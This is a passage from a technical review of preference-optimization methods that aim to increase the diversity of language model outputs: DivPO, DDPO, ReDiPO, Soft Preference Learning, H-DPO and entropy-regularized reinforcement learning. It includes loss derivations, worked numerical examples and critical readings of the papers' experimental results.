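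Raising the starting model's sampling temperature or changing β in DPO can also increase diversity. Lanchantin and colleagues varied both and found that, at any given mean reward, DivPO was at least as diverse as these alternatives. This is better evidence for DivPO than a result at any single value of ρ, because it compares the methods across the whole trade-off between reward and diversity.

The other two criteria also increased diversity as ρ rose, but less strongly. Word frequency gave 45.6 different words at a win rate of about 69%, while probability gave 54.3 at nearly the same win rate. The judge criterion gave 42.3 words at a win rate of 72%. Probability did better than word frequency even though the test counts words, which is a little surprising. The much larger judge model brought no visible advantage here.

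### Full stories

The gain is smaller when the keywords are turned into stories. Lanchantin and colleagues gave each keyword list to the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which wrote a one-paragraph story containing the words. The trained models supplied only the keywords, so this experiment tests whether varied keywords lead to varied stories. It does not test DivPO training on stories.

With keywords from DivPO at ρ = 30%, the 16 stories for a title contained 814 different words, compared with 708 with keywords from DPO and 766 with keywords from the starting model. That was 15% more than with DPO, but the mean reward was 2.3% lower. At ρ = 10%, the stories contained 4% more different words than with DPO, and the mean reward was just under 1% lower.

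Some of the new vocabulary is dubious. The paper includes four DivPO stories about "The City of Lost Sounds", which contain phrases such as "faint echoicism", "luminesce interventions" and "Echter harmonies". These phrases raise a count of different words as much as a good new image would. None of the diversity measures in this experiment captures whether the plots differ.

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) reports tests of DPO and GRPO on the same Llama model that counted functionally diverse responses, meaning responses that differ in a way that matters for the task. The count did not collapse after training and sometimes rose. Part of the diversity loss that DivPO repairs may therefore be a loss of varied wording, at least on some tasks.

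### General instructions

The latest version of the paper, from May 2025, adds a test on general instruction-following. Its abstract reports 46.2% more diversity than DPO and a 2.4% higher win rate. The 2.4% is again a relative gain, since the win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 41.30% to 42.29%, or about one percentage point. Such a small difference is better read as a sign that quality did not fall than as an improvement.

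Lanchantin and colleagues also varied the number of candidates per training prompt. With 16, 32 or 64 candidates, DivPO at ρ = 10% produced 12% to 19% more different words than DPO did with the same number, and its mean reward was very slightly higher each time. This is the paper's most encouraging result for someone who wants a modest gain with little downside. DivPO's responses were up to 3% longer, which may explain a small part of the gain in different words.

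At higher thresholds, DivPO's mean reward was lower with 64 candidates than with 16. At ρ = 40%, it was 0.176 with 16 candidates and 0.144 with 64, while DPO's stayed close to 0.18. At ρ = 50%, DivPO's mean reward was 0.170 with 16 candidates and 0.124 with 64. DivPO remained more diverse than DPO throughout, but the number of candidates matters more at these thresholds than Lanchantin and colleagues suggest when they call DivPO robust to it at every ρ.

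The selection rule probably explains this. The worst response in a larger set of candidates tends to be worse, which lowers the cut-off for the high pool. A larger set also gives DivPO more odd responses to choose from above that cut-off. A value of ρ tuned with 16 candidates may therefore be too permissive with 64.

### Answers missing from the pool

DivPO can only choose from responses the model has sampled. An answer that the model gives once in a hundred attempts has a 27% chance of appearing among 32 samples. An answer it gives once in a thousand attempts has a 3% chance, and it would take 693 samples to raise that to 50%. If earlier training has nearly eliminated an answer, DivPO will almost never select it as the chosen response, however good it is.

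*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) acknowledges the same limit for a method that picks a varied subset of responses at generation time. The pool's coverage limits how diverse the subset can be. Generating the pool also takes far more compute than selecting from it, so enlarging the pool to find rare answers is computationally demanding.

DivPO can partly overcome this limit because training changes the model. A model that learns to use less common words for one story title may do so for another, and in online training a slightly more varied model will produce slightly more varied candidates. Neither effect will reliably bring back a particular lost answer. Samuel and colleagues instead take candidates from the base model, which often still produces answers that the instruct model has stopped giving.

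## Weighting pairs by diversity and restoring answers from the base model

DivPO leaves out most of the responses it samples. A developer with a fixed collection of preference pairs, such as stories that people wrote and rated, may prefer to keep every pair and give some more weight. *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) does this with Diversified DPO (DDPO), which multiplies each pair's loss by a weight that is larger when the chosen response differs more from other responses to the same prompt.

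### The weighted loss

With δ_c as the weight of the chosen response, the loss for one pair is

L = −δ_c log σ( β log( π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x) ) − β log( π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x) ) ).

The weight starts as the response's average embedding distance from all other responses to the prompt, which Chung and colleagues call its deviation. They rescale the deviations to run from 0 to 1, then multiply them all by the same factor so that they add up to the number of responses. Four stories with deviations of 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.55 would get weights of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2.5, so the most typical story would have no influence as a chosen response, however good it was.

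If a prompt has only two responses, their distances are equal, so both weights are 1 and DDPO is the same as DPO. The median prompt in the training data had two responses, so the weights changed nothing for at least half of the prompts. However, at least 65% of the stories came from prompts with more than two responses.

To see what the weights do to the optimum, suppose annotators compare y₁ and y₂ many times and sometimes disagree, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. The weighted loss is then lowest when

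β log( π(y₁) / π_ref(y₁) ) − β log( π(y₂) / π_ref(y₂) ) = r(y₁) − r(y₂) + log( δ₁ / δ₂ ).

The weight therefore acts like a bonus of log δ added to the reward. At β = 0.1, the value Chung and colleagues used, doubling a story's weight would multiply its odds against an equally good story by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The effect in their actual training is much smaller because each story appears in only one pair and the same two stories are never compared again with the opposite label. The weights then mainly determine how strongly each pair influences the updates, and the result depends on how long training lasts.

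Chung and colleagues also apply the weight to odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which starts from the base model and needs no reference model. Their version, DORPO, has the loss

L = −δ_c [ log π(y_c | x) + λ log σ( log( odds(y_c) / odds(y_r) ) ) ],

where odds(y) = π(y | x) / (1 − π(y | x)). The first term trains the model to imitate the chosen response, and the second raises its odds relative to the rejected one. Rare winners count for more in both.

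### Stories from Reddit

The training data came from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post story ideas and others write the stories. Chung and colleagues used 421,330 stories for 95,805 prompts and treated the story with more upvotes in each pair as the better one. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, then had each model write four stories for each of 1,000 new prompts. A reward model trained to predict upvotes scored the quality of these stories. Its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.51 with real upvotes, so they are a rough measure of quality.

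Weights based on story content gave more varied content than DPO, and weights based on a style embedding gave more varied style. Using both weights together increased both kinds of variety. The reward fell below DPO's in two of the six DDPO models and held steady or rose in the other four. The best model, a Llama trained with both weights, came close to the diversity of the human stories. The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range* reported a 23% increase in diversity with a 5% lower quality score. The 5% figure is hard to interpret because the reward runs from −1 to 1, and a percentage change means little on a scale that crosses zero.

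These diversity scores come from the same two embedding models used to set the training weights, which makes the human evaluation more important. Five of the paper's authors compared sets of four summarized stories without knowing which model had written which. They could answer that it was hard to decide.

| DDPO compared with | Set with the best story (DDPO / other) | More diverse set (DDPO / other) |
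|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68% / 24% | 100% / 0% |
| DPO | 50% / 34% | 62% / 26% |

The advantage over GPT-4o is clear, but DPO is the fairer comparison because it used the same stories. Compared with DPO, the difference in quality was not statistically significant. The difference in diversity was significant, but the evaluators agreed with one another only slightly more than they would by chance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement).

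Some of the added variety may come from drifting off the prompt. For the prompt "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now," all four DPO stories involved a king, a royal heir or another ruler, but two of the four DDPO summaries mentioned no ruler. One was about a couple sheltering from a storm, and the other was about a child who meets spirits while diving. Embedding distances can also miss deeper similarities. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 conference paper, found that emotional arcs and types of opening still collapsed in a model trained with diversity-preserving techniques.

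DDPO needs several responses per prompt. When Chung and colleagues allowed at most four, its reward dropped below DPO's, probably because more of the chosen stories had a weight of zero. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 restored the reward to DPO's level, and using higher-quality chosen stories raised it further. Both changes reduced diversity somewhat, but the models remained more diverse than those trained with DPO or DivPO. With more responses per prompt, DDPO was also more diverse than both, at a similar or slightly lower reward.

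### Four scores in one weight

Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, argue that creativity takes more than diversity. They replace δ_c with a sum of four scores for the chosen response,

λ_d δ + λ_n ν + λ_s ξ + λ_q γ,

and rescale each score to lie between 0 and 1. With λ_d = 1 and the other coefficients at 0, this is the DDPO loss.

| Score | Calculation |
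|---|---|
| Diversity, δ | Average embedding distance from the other chosen responses to the prompt |
| Novelty, ν | Absolute difference between the response's DSI and that of the whole set of chosen responses |
| Surprise, ξ | Perplexity under Gemma-2-27B, which is higher for less probable text |
| Quality, γ | Score from a reward model |

Novelty is an absolute difference, so a response counts as novel whether its words are unusually close in meaning or unusually far apart. The scores are added, so a surprising response can receive a large weight even if its quality score is low. Given the prompt "At a sleepover we ...", the model trained for surprise wrote that the guests operate on each other to implant a permanent adrenaline gland.

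The training set contains 42,058 pairs of human answers to 142 prompts, mostly from psychological tests of creativity, such as finding a new use for a rope. Each model trained on a single score did best on that score. Adding the quality score to another score improved quality but lowered that other score. Ismayilzada and colleagues tried weighting coefficients from 0 to 2 and got the largest gains at 0.5 for most scores. On NoveltyBench, their models gave more distinct answers than the same model after supervised fine-tuning alone, but had lower quality scores.

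In a human evaluation with 320 comparisons, 15 participants judged which of two sentence endings was more creative. The version trained for novelty, diversity and surprise beat every baseline, including GPT-4o and ordinary DPO, and the version also trained for quality did slightly worse. The participants saw only the four endings per prompt with the highest automatic creativity scores from each model, so the test provides little evidence about typical outputs. They also compared single endings, so the test did not measure whether a model's answers vary.

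The training set includes 424 pairs of answers to questions about revenge or sabotage. Ismayilzada and colleagues noticed that their models were more likely to produce unsafe or toxic responses, even when the prompt did not ask for them.

### ReDiPO: candidates from the base model

Both weighting methods train on human writing, which contains ideas the model might rarely produce. Chung and colleagues found that even their ordinary DPO models produced more diverse output than commercial instruct models, and suggest that this was because the stories they trained on were varied. Most developers have no such collection of human writing for their prompts. ReDiPO, by Samuel and colleagues, uses answers from the base model instead.

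For each of 5,535 open-ended prompts, ReDiPO samples 16 responses from the base model and 16 from the instruct model. Base model responses often ramble or don't address the request, so the instruct model rewrites each one in its own style, with instructions to keep the topic, answer, stance and facts. One researcher checked 30 rewrites per model.

| Model | Topic fully kept | Partly kept | Not kept | Fully or partly kept |
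|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 2 | 4 | 86.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21 | 7 | 2 | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 15 | 6 | 9 | 70.0% |

Several of Qwen's base responses were empty or incoherent and had nothing to keep, so the rewritten answers in those cases presumably came from the instruct model instead.

Next, a language model judge removes unsafe responses, and a reward model R removes weak ones. A response stays only if

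R(x, y) ≥ 0.85 μ,

where μ is the average score of the instruct model's responses to that prompt. This rule has a quirk, because the reward can be negative. If μ is 20, the cut-off is 17, but if μ is −10, the cut-off is −8.5, which is stricter than the average itself. ReDiPO then drops any prompt with fewer than ten responses left, or fewer than two from the base model. For Llama, this removed about 65% of the prompts and left 15,957 pairs from 1,925 prompts.

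Each remaining response gets the nearest-neighbour diversity score D, which is one minus its highest cosine similarity to any other candidate. Two responses, r_i and r_j, can form a pair only if

| R(x, r_i) − R(x, r_j) | ≤ ε,

with ε = 6. The one with the higher D becomes the chosen response. ReDiPO ranks the pairs by their difference in D, lets no response appear in more than 16 pairs, and keeps the top α = 25% for each prompt. Ordinary DPO on the instruct model follows.

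The reward limit is meant to make DPO learn about diversity rather than quality, but a limit of 6 is generous. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry scale, people would prefer the higher-scoring response 99.8% of the time at a gap of 6, yet ReDiPO could still label the lower-scoring one as chosen.

The nearest-neighbour score also behaves differently from DDPO's average distance. In a hypothetical set of 32 answers about combat sports, two answers have a cosine similarity of 0.9 if they name the same sport and 0.4 otherwise.

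| Sport | Answers | Average distance | Nearest-neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 28 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Wrestling | 2 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Judo | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Karate | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Wrestling is almost as unusual as judo when measured by average distance, but as redundant as boxing when measured by nearest-neighbour distance. With nearest-neighbour distance, ReDiPO could use wrestling as a rejected answer just because it was sampled twice. Sampling more candidates makes such repeats more common.

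### What each step contributes

Samuel and colleagues removed one component at a time when training Olmo-3-7B. For HarmBench, lower is better.

| Version | distinct₁₀ | MTBench | IFEval | HarmBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model (start) | 5.57 | 6.919 | 0.823 | 0.104 | 0.140 |
| Full ReDiPO | 7.43 | 7.050 | 0.843 | 0.083 | 0.140 |
| No quality filter | 7.21 | 6.706 | 0.832 | 0.092 | 0.139 |
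| No limit on reward gap | 7.18 | 6.890 | 0.823 | 0.096 | 0.137 |
| No rewriting | 6.64 | 6.812 | 0.826 | 0.100 | 0.137 |
| Random pairs | 5.76 | 6.956 | 0.832 | 0.104 | 0.131 |

Random pairing removed nearly all of the gain in diversity, and omitting the rewrite removed 0.79 of the 1.86 additional classes. The other two changes in distinct₁₀ are well within its 95% margin of error, about 0.5 for the full method.

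Samuel and colleagues conclude that the quality filter and the reward limit protect instruction-following and safety. Their results weakly support this but are too noisy to establish it. The margin on MTBench is about 0.35, and the paper gives the full method's score as 7.050 in this comparison but 6.956 elsewhere.

They also varied ε and α on the same model, with these results for distinct₁₀.

| Largest reward gap, ε | Top 10% of pairs | Top 25% | Top 50% |
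|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.30 | 6.93 | 7.17 |
| 3 | 7.00 | 7.09 | 7.18 |
| 6 | 7.35 | 7.43 | 7.23 |

A looser limit gave more diversity at every α, while MTBench fell from about 7.1 to 6.9. IFEval stayed between 0.824 and 0.843, and HarmBench moved between 0.083 and 0.113 without a clear trend. The paper's figures contradict its claims that α is nearly irrelevant and that 25% is always best or tied for best. At ε = 1, the score rises by 0.87 between the top 10% and the top 50%, and 50% is also best at ε = 3. Every run made one pass over its pairs, so keeping more pairs also meant training for longer, which may explain part of the rise.

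### Are missing answers the bottleneck?

Samuel and colleagues argue that post-training can remove good answers from the instruct model's samples, so methods such as DivPO cannot promote them. This is plausible because an answer that the instruct model gives one time in a thousand will probably be missing from its samples, but if the base model gives it 5% of the time, it has a 56% chance of appearing in 16 base samples. Base models also give more varied answers, with 8.17 classes for Olmo's base model compared with 5.57 for its instruct model. *Narrative Flattening* (2026), a study of fiction at successive training stages, cites work in which base models outperform aligned ones at creative writing and other tasks that require unpredictable output.

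In the ablations, adding the answers was not enough. Random pairing used the same pool, including the rewritten base responses, but reached only 5.76. This is weak evidence against the argument, because a base answer in random pairs is presumably rejected about as often as it is chosen, so training does not consistently make it more likely.

The drop without rewriting is a little more informative, but it has two possible explanations that the experiment cannot separate. Raw base responses are more likely to fail the quality filter, so fewer of the missing answers reach the training pairs. Rewriting also removes differences in style. Without it, a base response may score as diverse because it is badly formatted, and DPO may learn the formatting instead of the idea.

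Some evidence also suggests that the answers are rare rather than gone. System prompts asking for unusual answers raised Olmo's score from 5.57 to 6.34 and Qwen's from 2.56 to 3.75 without any training, though Llama's barely changed. When asked to name a combat sport, Llama's instruct model never mentioned Brazilian jiu-jitsu in ten answers. It appeared in one of ten answers after DivPO training and one of ten after ReDiPO.

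The experiments show that the unmodified DPO loss can restore a good deal of variety if the pairs consistently favour less redundant answers, but it is still unknown how much of that variety depends on the base model. Applying ReDiPO's scoring and pairing to 32 responses from the instruct model alone would settle this, but the ablations do not include that test. The comparison with DivPO does not answer the question, because DivPO also uses a different measure of diversity and a different pairing rule.

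The base model also cannot supply ideas it lacks, so *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) continues the base model's pretraining on a varied collection of creative writing before any reinforcement learning.

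## Separating the entropy bonus from the pull towards the reference model

The methods so far select or weight preference pairs differently, but those that train against a reference model keep the single coefficient β from DPO. Writing the KL penalty out as two sums shows that β controls two separate things:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) log π(y | x) − Σ_y π(y | x) log π_ref(y | x) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π).

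The KL divergence of the policy π from the reference model π_ref equals H(π, π_ref) − H(π). The entropy H(π) = −Σ_y π log π grows as the policy spreads its probability more widely. The cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) = −Σ_y π log π_ref grows as the policy more often produces responses that are improbable under the reference model. Subtracting β times the KL divergence from the reward therefore adds an entropy bonus and a penalty for straying from the reference, both with weight β. A developer who lowers β to let the model learn more from the reward also shrinks the entropy bonus.

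### Soft Preference Learning

Slocum and colleagues give the two terms separate weights in a method they call Soft Preference Learning (SPL). The objective is

E[r(x, y)] + α H(π) − β H(π, π_ref),

which is the ordinary KL-regularized objective when α = β. Collecting the terms gives

Σ_y π(y | x) ( r(x, y) + β log π_ref(y | x) − α log π(y | x) ) = α log Z(x) − α KL(π ‖ π*),

where

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x)^(β/α) exp( r(x, y) / α ) / Z(x).

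Only the KL term on the right depends on the policy, so the optimum is π*. Solving for the reward gives r = α log π* − β log π_ref + α log Z. As in DPO, Z cancels when the Bradley-Terry model compares two responses, which leaves the loss

L = −log σ( α log( π(y_c | x) / π(y_r | x) ) − β log( π_ref(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_r | x) ) ).

In the earlier example, A and B each had a reward of 1 and C had 0.9. With β fixed at 0.1, the optimum changes with α as follows.

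| Answer | Reference | α = 0.1 (DPO) | α = 0.2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.640 | 0.512 | 0.372 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.320 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.039 | 0.127 | 0.281 |

At α = 0.2, the reference probabilities enter as square roots, so A is 1.4 times as likely as B instead of twice as likely, and C's share more than triples. But bad answers also become more likely. An answer with C's reference probability but a reward of 0 would appear about once for every 130,000 As under DPO, and once for every 360 As at α = 0.2.

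### Majorities and rater noise

Slocum and colleagues are particularly concerned with cases where annotators disagree. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer y₁ to y₂, and the reference model gives both the same probability. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap is log 4, so the odds of y₁ against y₂ at the optimum are 4^(1/α). For DPO with β = 0.1, that is 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, and the model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. At α = 1 the odds are 4 to 1, the same as among the annotators. At α = 0.2 they are still 1,024 to 1, so a setting that preserves an answer with nearly equal reward gives the answer preferred by 20% of annotators a probability of only about 0.1%.

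Ordinary DPO with β = 1 would also give 4 to 1 here, but only because the reference model gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability. If the reference favoured y₂ by 9 to 1, DPO with β = 1 would give y₁ a probability of 31%, while SPL with α = 1 and β = 0.1 would give it 76%. In SPL, a small β weakens the reference's influence without sharpening the distribution.

Whether proportional output is desirable depends on why the annotators disagree. In HH-RLHF, the preference dataset from Slocum and colleagues' chat experiments, raters disagree 37% of the time, and much of this is thought to be random error. If everyone would prefer y₁ on reflection and 20% of the labels are mistakes, proportional training makes the model give the worse answer a fifth of the time. Sharpening then acts like a majority vote and removes the noise. Minority opinions and mistakes produce the same labels, so no choice of α can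 separate them. Slocum and colleagues suggest noise as one reason quality fell at large α, and they got their best results between α = β and α = 1.

### A temperature for whole responses

The SPL optimum is also the DPO optimum for the same β, raised to the power β/α and rescaled:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_DPO(y | x)^(β/α).

The ratio α/β therefore acts as a temperature on whole responses, which keeps them in the same order of probability. Ordinary temperature flattens the choice of each token separately, which can change that order. Suppose a model starts with token P 55% of the time and then continues with one phrase 60% of the time and four others 10% each. It starts with Q 45% of the time and then has two continuations, at 70% and 30%. The most likely response starts with P (33%), and the next most likely starts with Q (31.5%). At a token temperature of 2, their probabilities become 20% and 29%,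 because the four minor continuations after P gain the most.

Raising the ordinary temperature also quickly increases the total probability of useless tokens. Suppose a model assigns 99.9% to one sensible token and divides the remaining 0.1% equally among 100,000 others. At temperature 1.2, those others receive 2.1% in total, and at 1.4 they receive 16%.

The formula for SPL doesn't by itself prevent this, since it flattens the probabilities of nonsensical responses too, and these vastly outnumber sensible ones. The trained models may avoid the problem because the loss only compares responses in the dataset, so it never directly pushes the model towards random tokens.

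### Tests on Mistral-7B

Slocum and colleagues trained the open model Mistral-7B-Instruct with β = 0.1 and values of α/β from 1 to 11. They compared SPL with a DPO model sampled at higher temperatures, with or without a filter that removes improbable tokens. The filters were top-k, which keeps the k most probable tokens, top-p, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and min-p, which keeps tokens with at least a fixed fraction of the top token's probability.

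The SPL experiments compared three diversity scores with three quality scores, giving nine plots. The diversity scores were the embedding distance between responses and GPT-4o mini's ratings of how much the responses differed in logic and in content. The quality scores were Arena-Hard win rate, mean reward, and closeness to the reference model. SPL had a better quality-diversity frontier than plain temperature in all nine plots, and beat all the sampling filters in six. Because the filters need no retraining, SPL's advantage is less decisive than the comparison with plain temperature suggests.

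SPL's text remained mostly readable at α/β = 2, whereas DPO's text at a temperature of 1.4 drifted into fragments of code and broken words. However, one readable SPL response at α/β = 2 supported a claim about social class with a garbled quotation, which it attributed to Frantz Fanon with a page number.

For mathematics, Slocum and colleagues trained a different Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, and measured its pass@128 on 200 problems each from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (harder problems). They classed a GSM8K problem as hard if Mistral-7B-Instruct needed more than 64 attempts to solve it.

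| Problems | DPO | DPO, temperature 1.1 | SPL, α/β = 1.1 | SPL, α/β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, easy | 98.8% | 98.5% | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| GSM8K, medium | 85.3% | 80.2% | 81.1% | 74.4% |
| GSM8K, hard | 48.8% | 54.1% | 58.3% | 43.1% |
| MATH, easy | 92.8% | 94.5% | 92.6% | 86.1% |
| MATH, medium | 69.1% | 62.7% | 62.0% | 67.0% |
| MATH, hard | 28.0% | 30.6% | 29.2% | 31.9% |

On hard GSM8K problems, SPL at a ratio of 1.1 had a solve rate almost 10 percentage points higher than DPO's, but at 1.2 its rate was nearly 6 points lower than DPO's. On hard MATH problems, 1.2 was the better ratio. DPO at temperature 1 was best on medium problems, and on easy ones until the scores approached 100%. With a single attempt at easy GSM8K problems, it was right 34% of the time, while SPL at 1.1 was right 24% of the time. The difficulty groups are small, so a few problems could change the ranking.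 When Slocum and colleagues added min-p to both methods, DPO did best on hard GSM8K problems and SPL did best on hard MATH problems.

SPL must have gained on hard GSM8K problems by spreading its successes more evenly across them, because its success rate per attempt was lower than DPO's (1.24% versus 1.43%). If DPO had a 1.43% success rate on every hard problem, it would solve 84% of them in 128 attempts. It solved 49%, so its successes were concentrated on some of the problems. Slocum and colleagues attribute SPL's gain to greater variance in success rates, but this seems backwards, because greater variance across problems lowers pass@k when the average success rate stays the same.

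SPL also improved calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, on the multiple-choice tests MMLU and TruthfulQA. Compared with supervised fine-tuning alone, DPO made the model more overconfident, while SPL at higher ratios made it better calibrated at similar accuracy. However, each answer is a letter that takes up a single token, and Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary temperature works well in that case.

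### Preference matching

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, start with the distribution they want and work back to the regularizer. They want the policy to match the preferences expressed by the reward model:

π(y | x) = exp( r(x, y) ) / Σ_y′ exp( r(x, y′) ).

Suppose the objective is Σ_i π_i ( r_i + R(π_i) ) for some unknown function R. At the maximum, r_i + R(π_i) + π_i R′(π_i) must be the same for every response. Under the desired distribution, r_i is log π_i plus a constant, so

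R(π) + π R′(π) = −log π + constant.

The left side is the derivative of π R(π). Integrating and dividing by π gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂ / π.

The terms with C₁ and C₂ only add constants to the objective, and the average of −log π is the entropy. The regularizer must therefore be entropy with a weight of 1 and no reference term, which is SPL with α = 1 and β = 0. In the three-answer example, A and B would each get a probability of 0.344, and C would get 0.311.

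This makes sense only if reward gaps measure how strongly people prefer one response to another. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, each correct answer would be only 2.7 times as likely as each wrong one. Xiao and colleagues therefore want to use preference matching only for prompts with no single correct answer.

With no reference term, the method also failed to produce natural text. Perplexity, where lower is better, was 2,344 for the small model OPT-1.3B, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this happens because there are so many possible responses. A vocabulary of 50,272 tokens allows 50,272ᴸ responses of length L, and nearly all of them are meaningless. Even if each meaningless response has a tiny probability, their combined probability can be large.

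The proposed solution, conditional preference matching, uses the entropy bonus only where the reference probability is above a threshold and the ordinary KL penalty elsewhere. The tested thresholds range from 0.1 to 0.5. A whole response is almost never that probable, so the threshold presumably applies to single tokens.

Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses to a prompt and compared their relative probabilities under the policy with the reward model's preference between them. The average divergence fell from 2.23 under ordinary RLHF to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. It is less clear that the text became more varied. At the setting that gave 1.57, Llama's average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens, and entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79. These entropy figures are so small that they are probably per-token averages. If so, the total entropy of a response still rose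 because responses were more than twice as long, which shows that a bonus for whole-response entropy can reward length as well as variety.

### H-DPO and the case for sharpening

Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2024), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, split the KL penalty in the same way and arrive at the same loss, but use it mainly to reduce entropy. Their method, H-DPO, usually sets α/β below 1. They note that people often sample from finished models at temperatures below 1 because the answers are better. They think training the sharper distribution directly makes more sense than sharpening it afterwards, which doesn't guarantee that the result is still optimal.

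They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback with three random seeds. The table includes HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks. Lower self-BLEU and higher distinct-2 mean more varied wording.

| α/β | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval | Self-BLEU | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 28.7 | 27.8 | 59.9 | 0.391 | 0.574 |
| 0.9 | 28.8 | 29.6 | 60.9 | 0.364 | 0.590 |
| 1 (DPO) | 26.4 | 28.8 | 59.6 | 0.326 | 0.633 |
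| 1.1 | – | – | – | 0.293 | 0.652 |
| 1.2 | – | – | – | 0.252 | 0.690 |

The ratio clearly controls how varied the wording is at temperature 1. Mild sharpening improved the average scores, but the gains are small, and those on GSM8K are about as large as the reported variation.

On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, sharpened models sampled at higher temperatures had higher entropy than DPO at the same accuracy, which is a more awkward result for SPL. When the temperature can be chosen freely, sharper training may allow more variety without a loss of accuracy, at least on multiple-choice questions. Sharpening also generally improved pass@k on GSM8K, but on HumanEval a ratio of 1.1 did better once k exceeded 100. Omura and colleagues attribute this to coding problems having more valid solutions.

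The two sets of experiments conflict less than they seem to. Slocum and colleagues found that flattening helped only on hard mathematics problems with many attempts, and they did not test ratios below 1. Omura and colleagues tested on all of GSM8K, whose easier problems may favour a sharper model.

### Entropy bonuses in online reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning used entropy bonuses long before language models, mainly to keep a policy exploring. These bonuses are usually orders of magnitude smaller than the α in SPL, as Slocum and colleagues point out. A common version for language models adds

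c · H( π(· | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}) )

to the objective at each position t, where c is a small coefficient and the entropy is that of the next token.

The entropy bonus is meant to counter, at the level of tokens, the feedback loop that also narrows online DPO. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces the loss of entropy mainly to tokens with positive advantages, since most of these were already probable. Negative advantages tend to raise entropy by taking probability away from common tokens.

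A language model can often gain entropy most easily by spreading probability over tokens that make no sense. The entropy of a whole response equals the expected sum of its token entropies, so token-level bonuses can cause the same problem that made plain preference matching produce unreadable text. *TRE* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens with the ten or so actions in an Atari game. If the bonus moves a total probability ε to invalid tokens at each step, a response of T tokens avoids them all with probability (1 − ε)ᵀ. With ε = 0.0001, this probability is 95% for 512 tokens but only 44% for 8,192. The argument is a little too pessimistic, since a model can sometimes recover from a bad token.

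Their experiments on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct broadly support it. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model uses arithmetic to reach a target number, small bonuses helped when responses could have at most 32 tokens. At 512 tokens, even the smallest bonus no longer helped, and a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated almost all of the model's 64% accuracy. On MATH, every bonus was harmful once the limit reached 4,096 tokens.

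*Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how narrow the usable range of entropy coefficients can be. With a coefficient of 0.005, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's probabilities for the first token were nearly uniform across the vocabulary by step 40 of training, and its answers were mostly meaningless. A coefficient of 0.001 avoided this but barely raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests, from 44.2% without the bonus to 44.5%.

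Both groups therefore limit where the bonus applies. Huang and colleagues compute entropy only over plausible tokens, either the top two or the smallest set that holds 99% of the probability. Using the 99% set raised accuracy on Countdown from 64.1% to 67.0% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 72.4% to 75.3% for a 7-billion-parameter model. The ordinary bonus did worse than no bonus in four of six comparisons, though the differences in accuracy were all below one percentage point.

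Jiang and colleagues also restrict the bonus to positions where the model is most uncertain, and aim to keep entropy near its starting level instead of maximizing it. Their model's average accuracy rose to 46.1%. They select positions because only a few tokens in a chain of reasoning have high entropy. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) argues that a uniform bonus disrupts the low-entropy majority, and that raising entropy only at the uncertain positions works better.

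However, choosing positions may not be enough. When Huang and colleagues trained only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, results were worse than with ordinary training in two of six comparisons. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) still describes the role of entropy regularization as less clear in language model training than in classical reinforcement learning.

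The evidence on diversity is also indirect. Jiang and colleagues report better pass@k, which suggests that the model explores more solutions. Huang and colleagues report accuracy, reward and the model's confidence in its top token, which was lower with their method. But that confidence would also be lower if the model only varied the wording of the same answer.

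## Replacing the reverse KL penalty with forward KL and other divergences

Soft Preference Learning keeps reverse KL but gives its two halves separate weights. Other researchers have replaced reverse KL with a different measure of distance from the reference model, most often forward KL:

KL(π_ref ‖ π) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) log( π_ref(y | x) / π(y | x) ).

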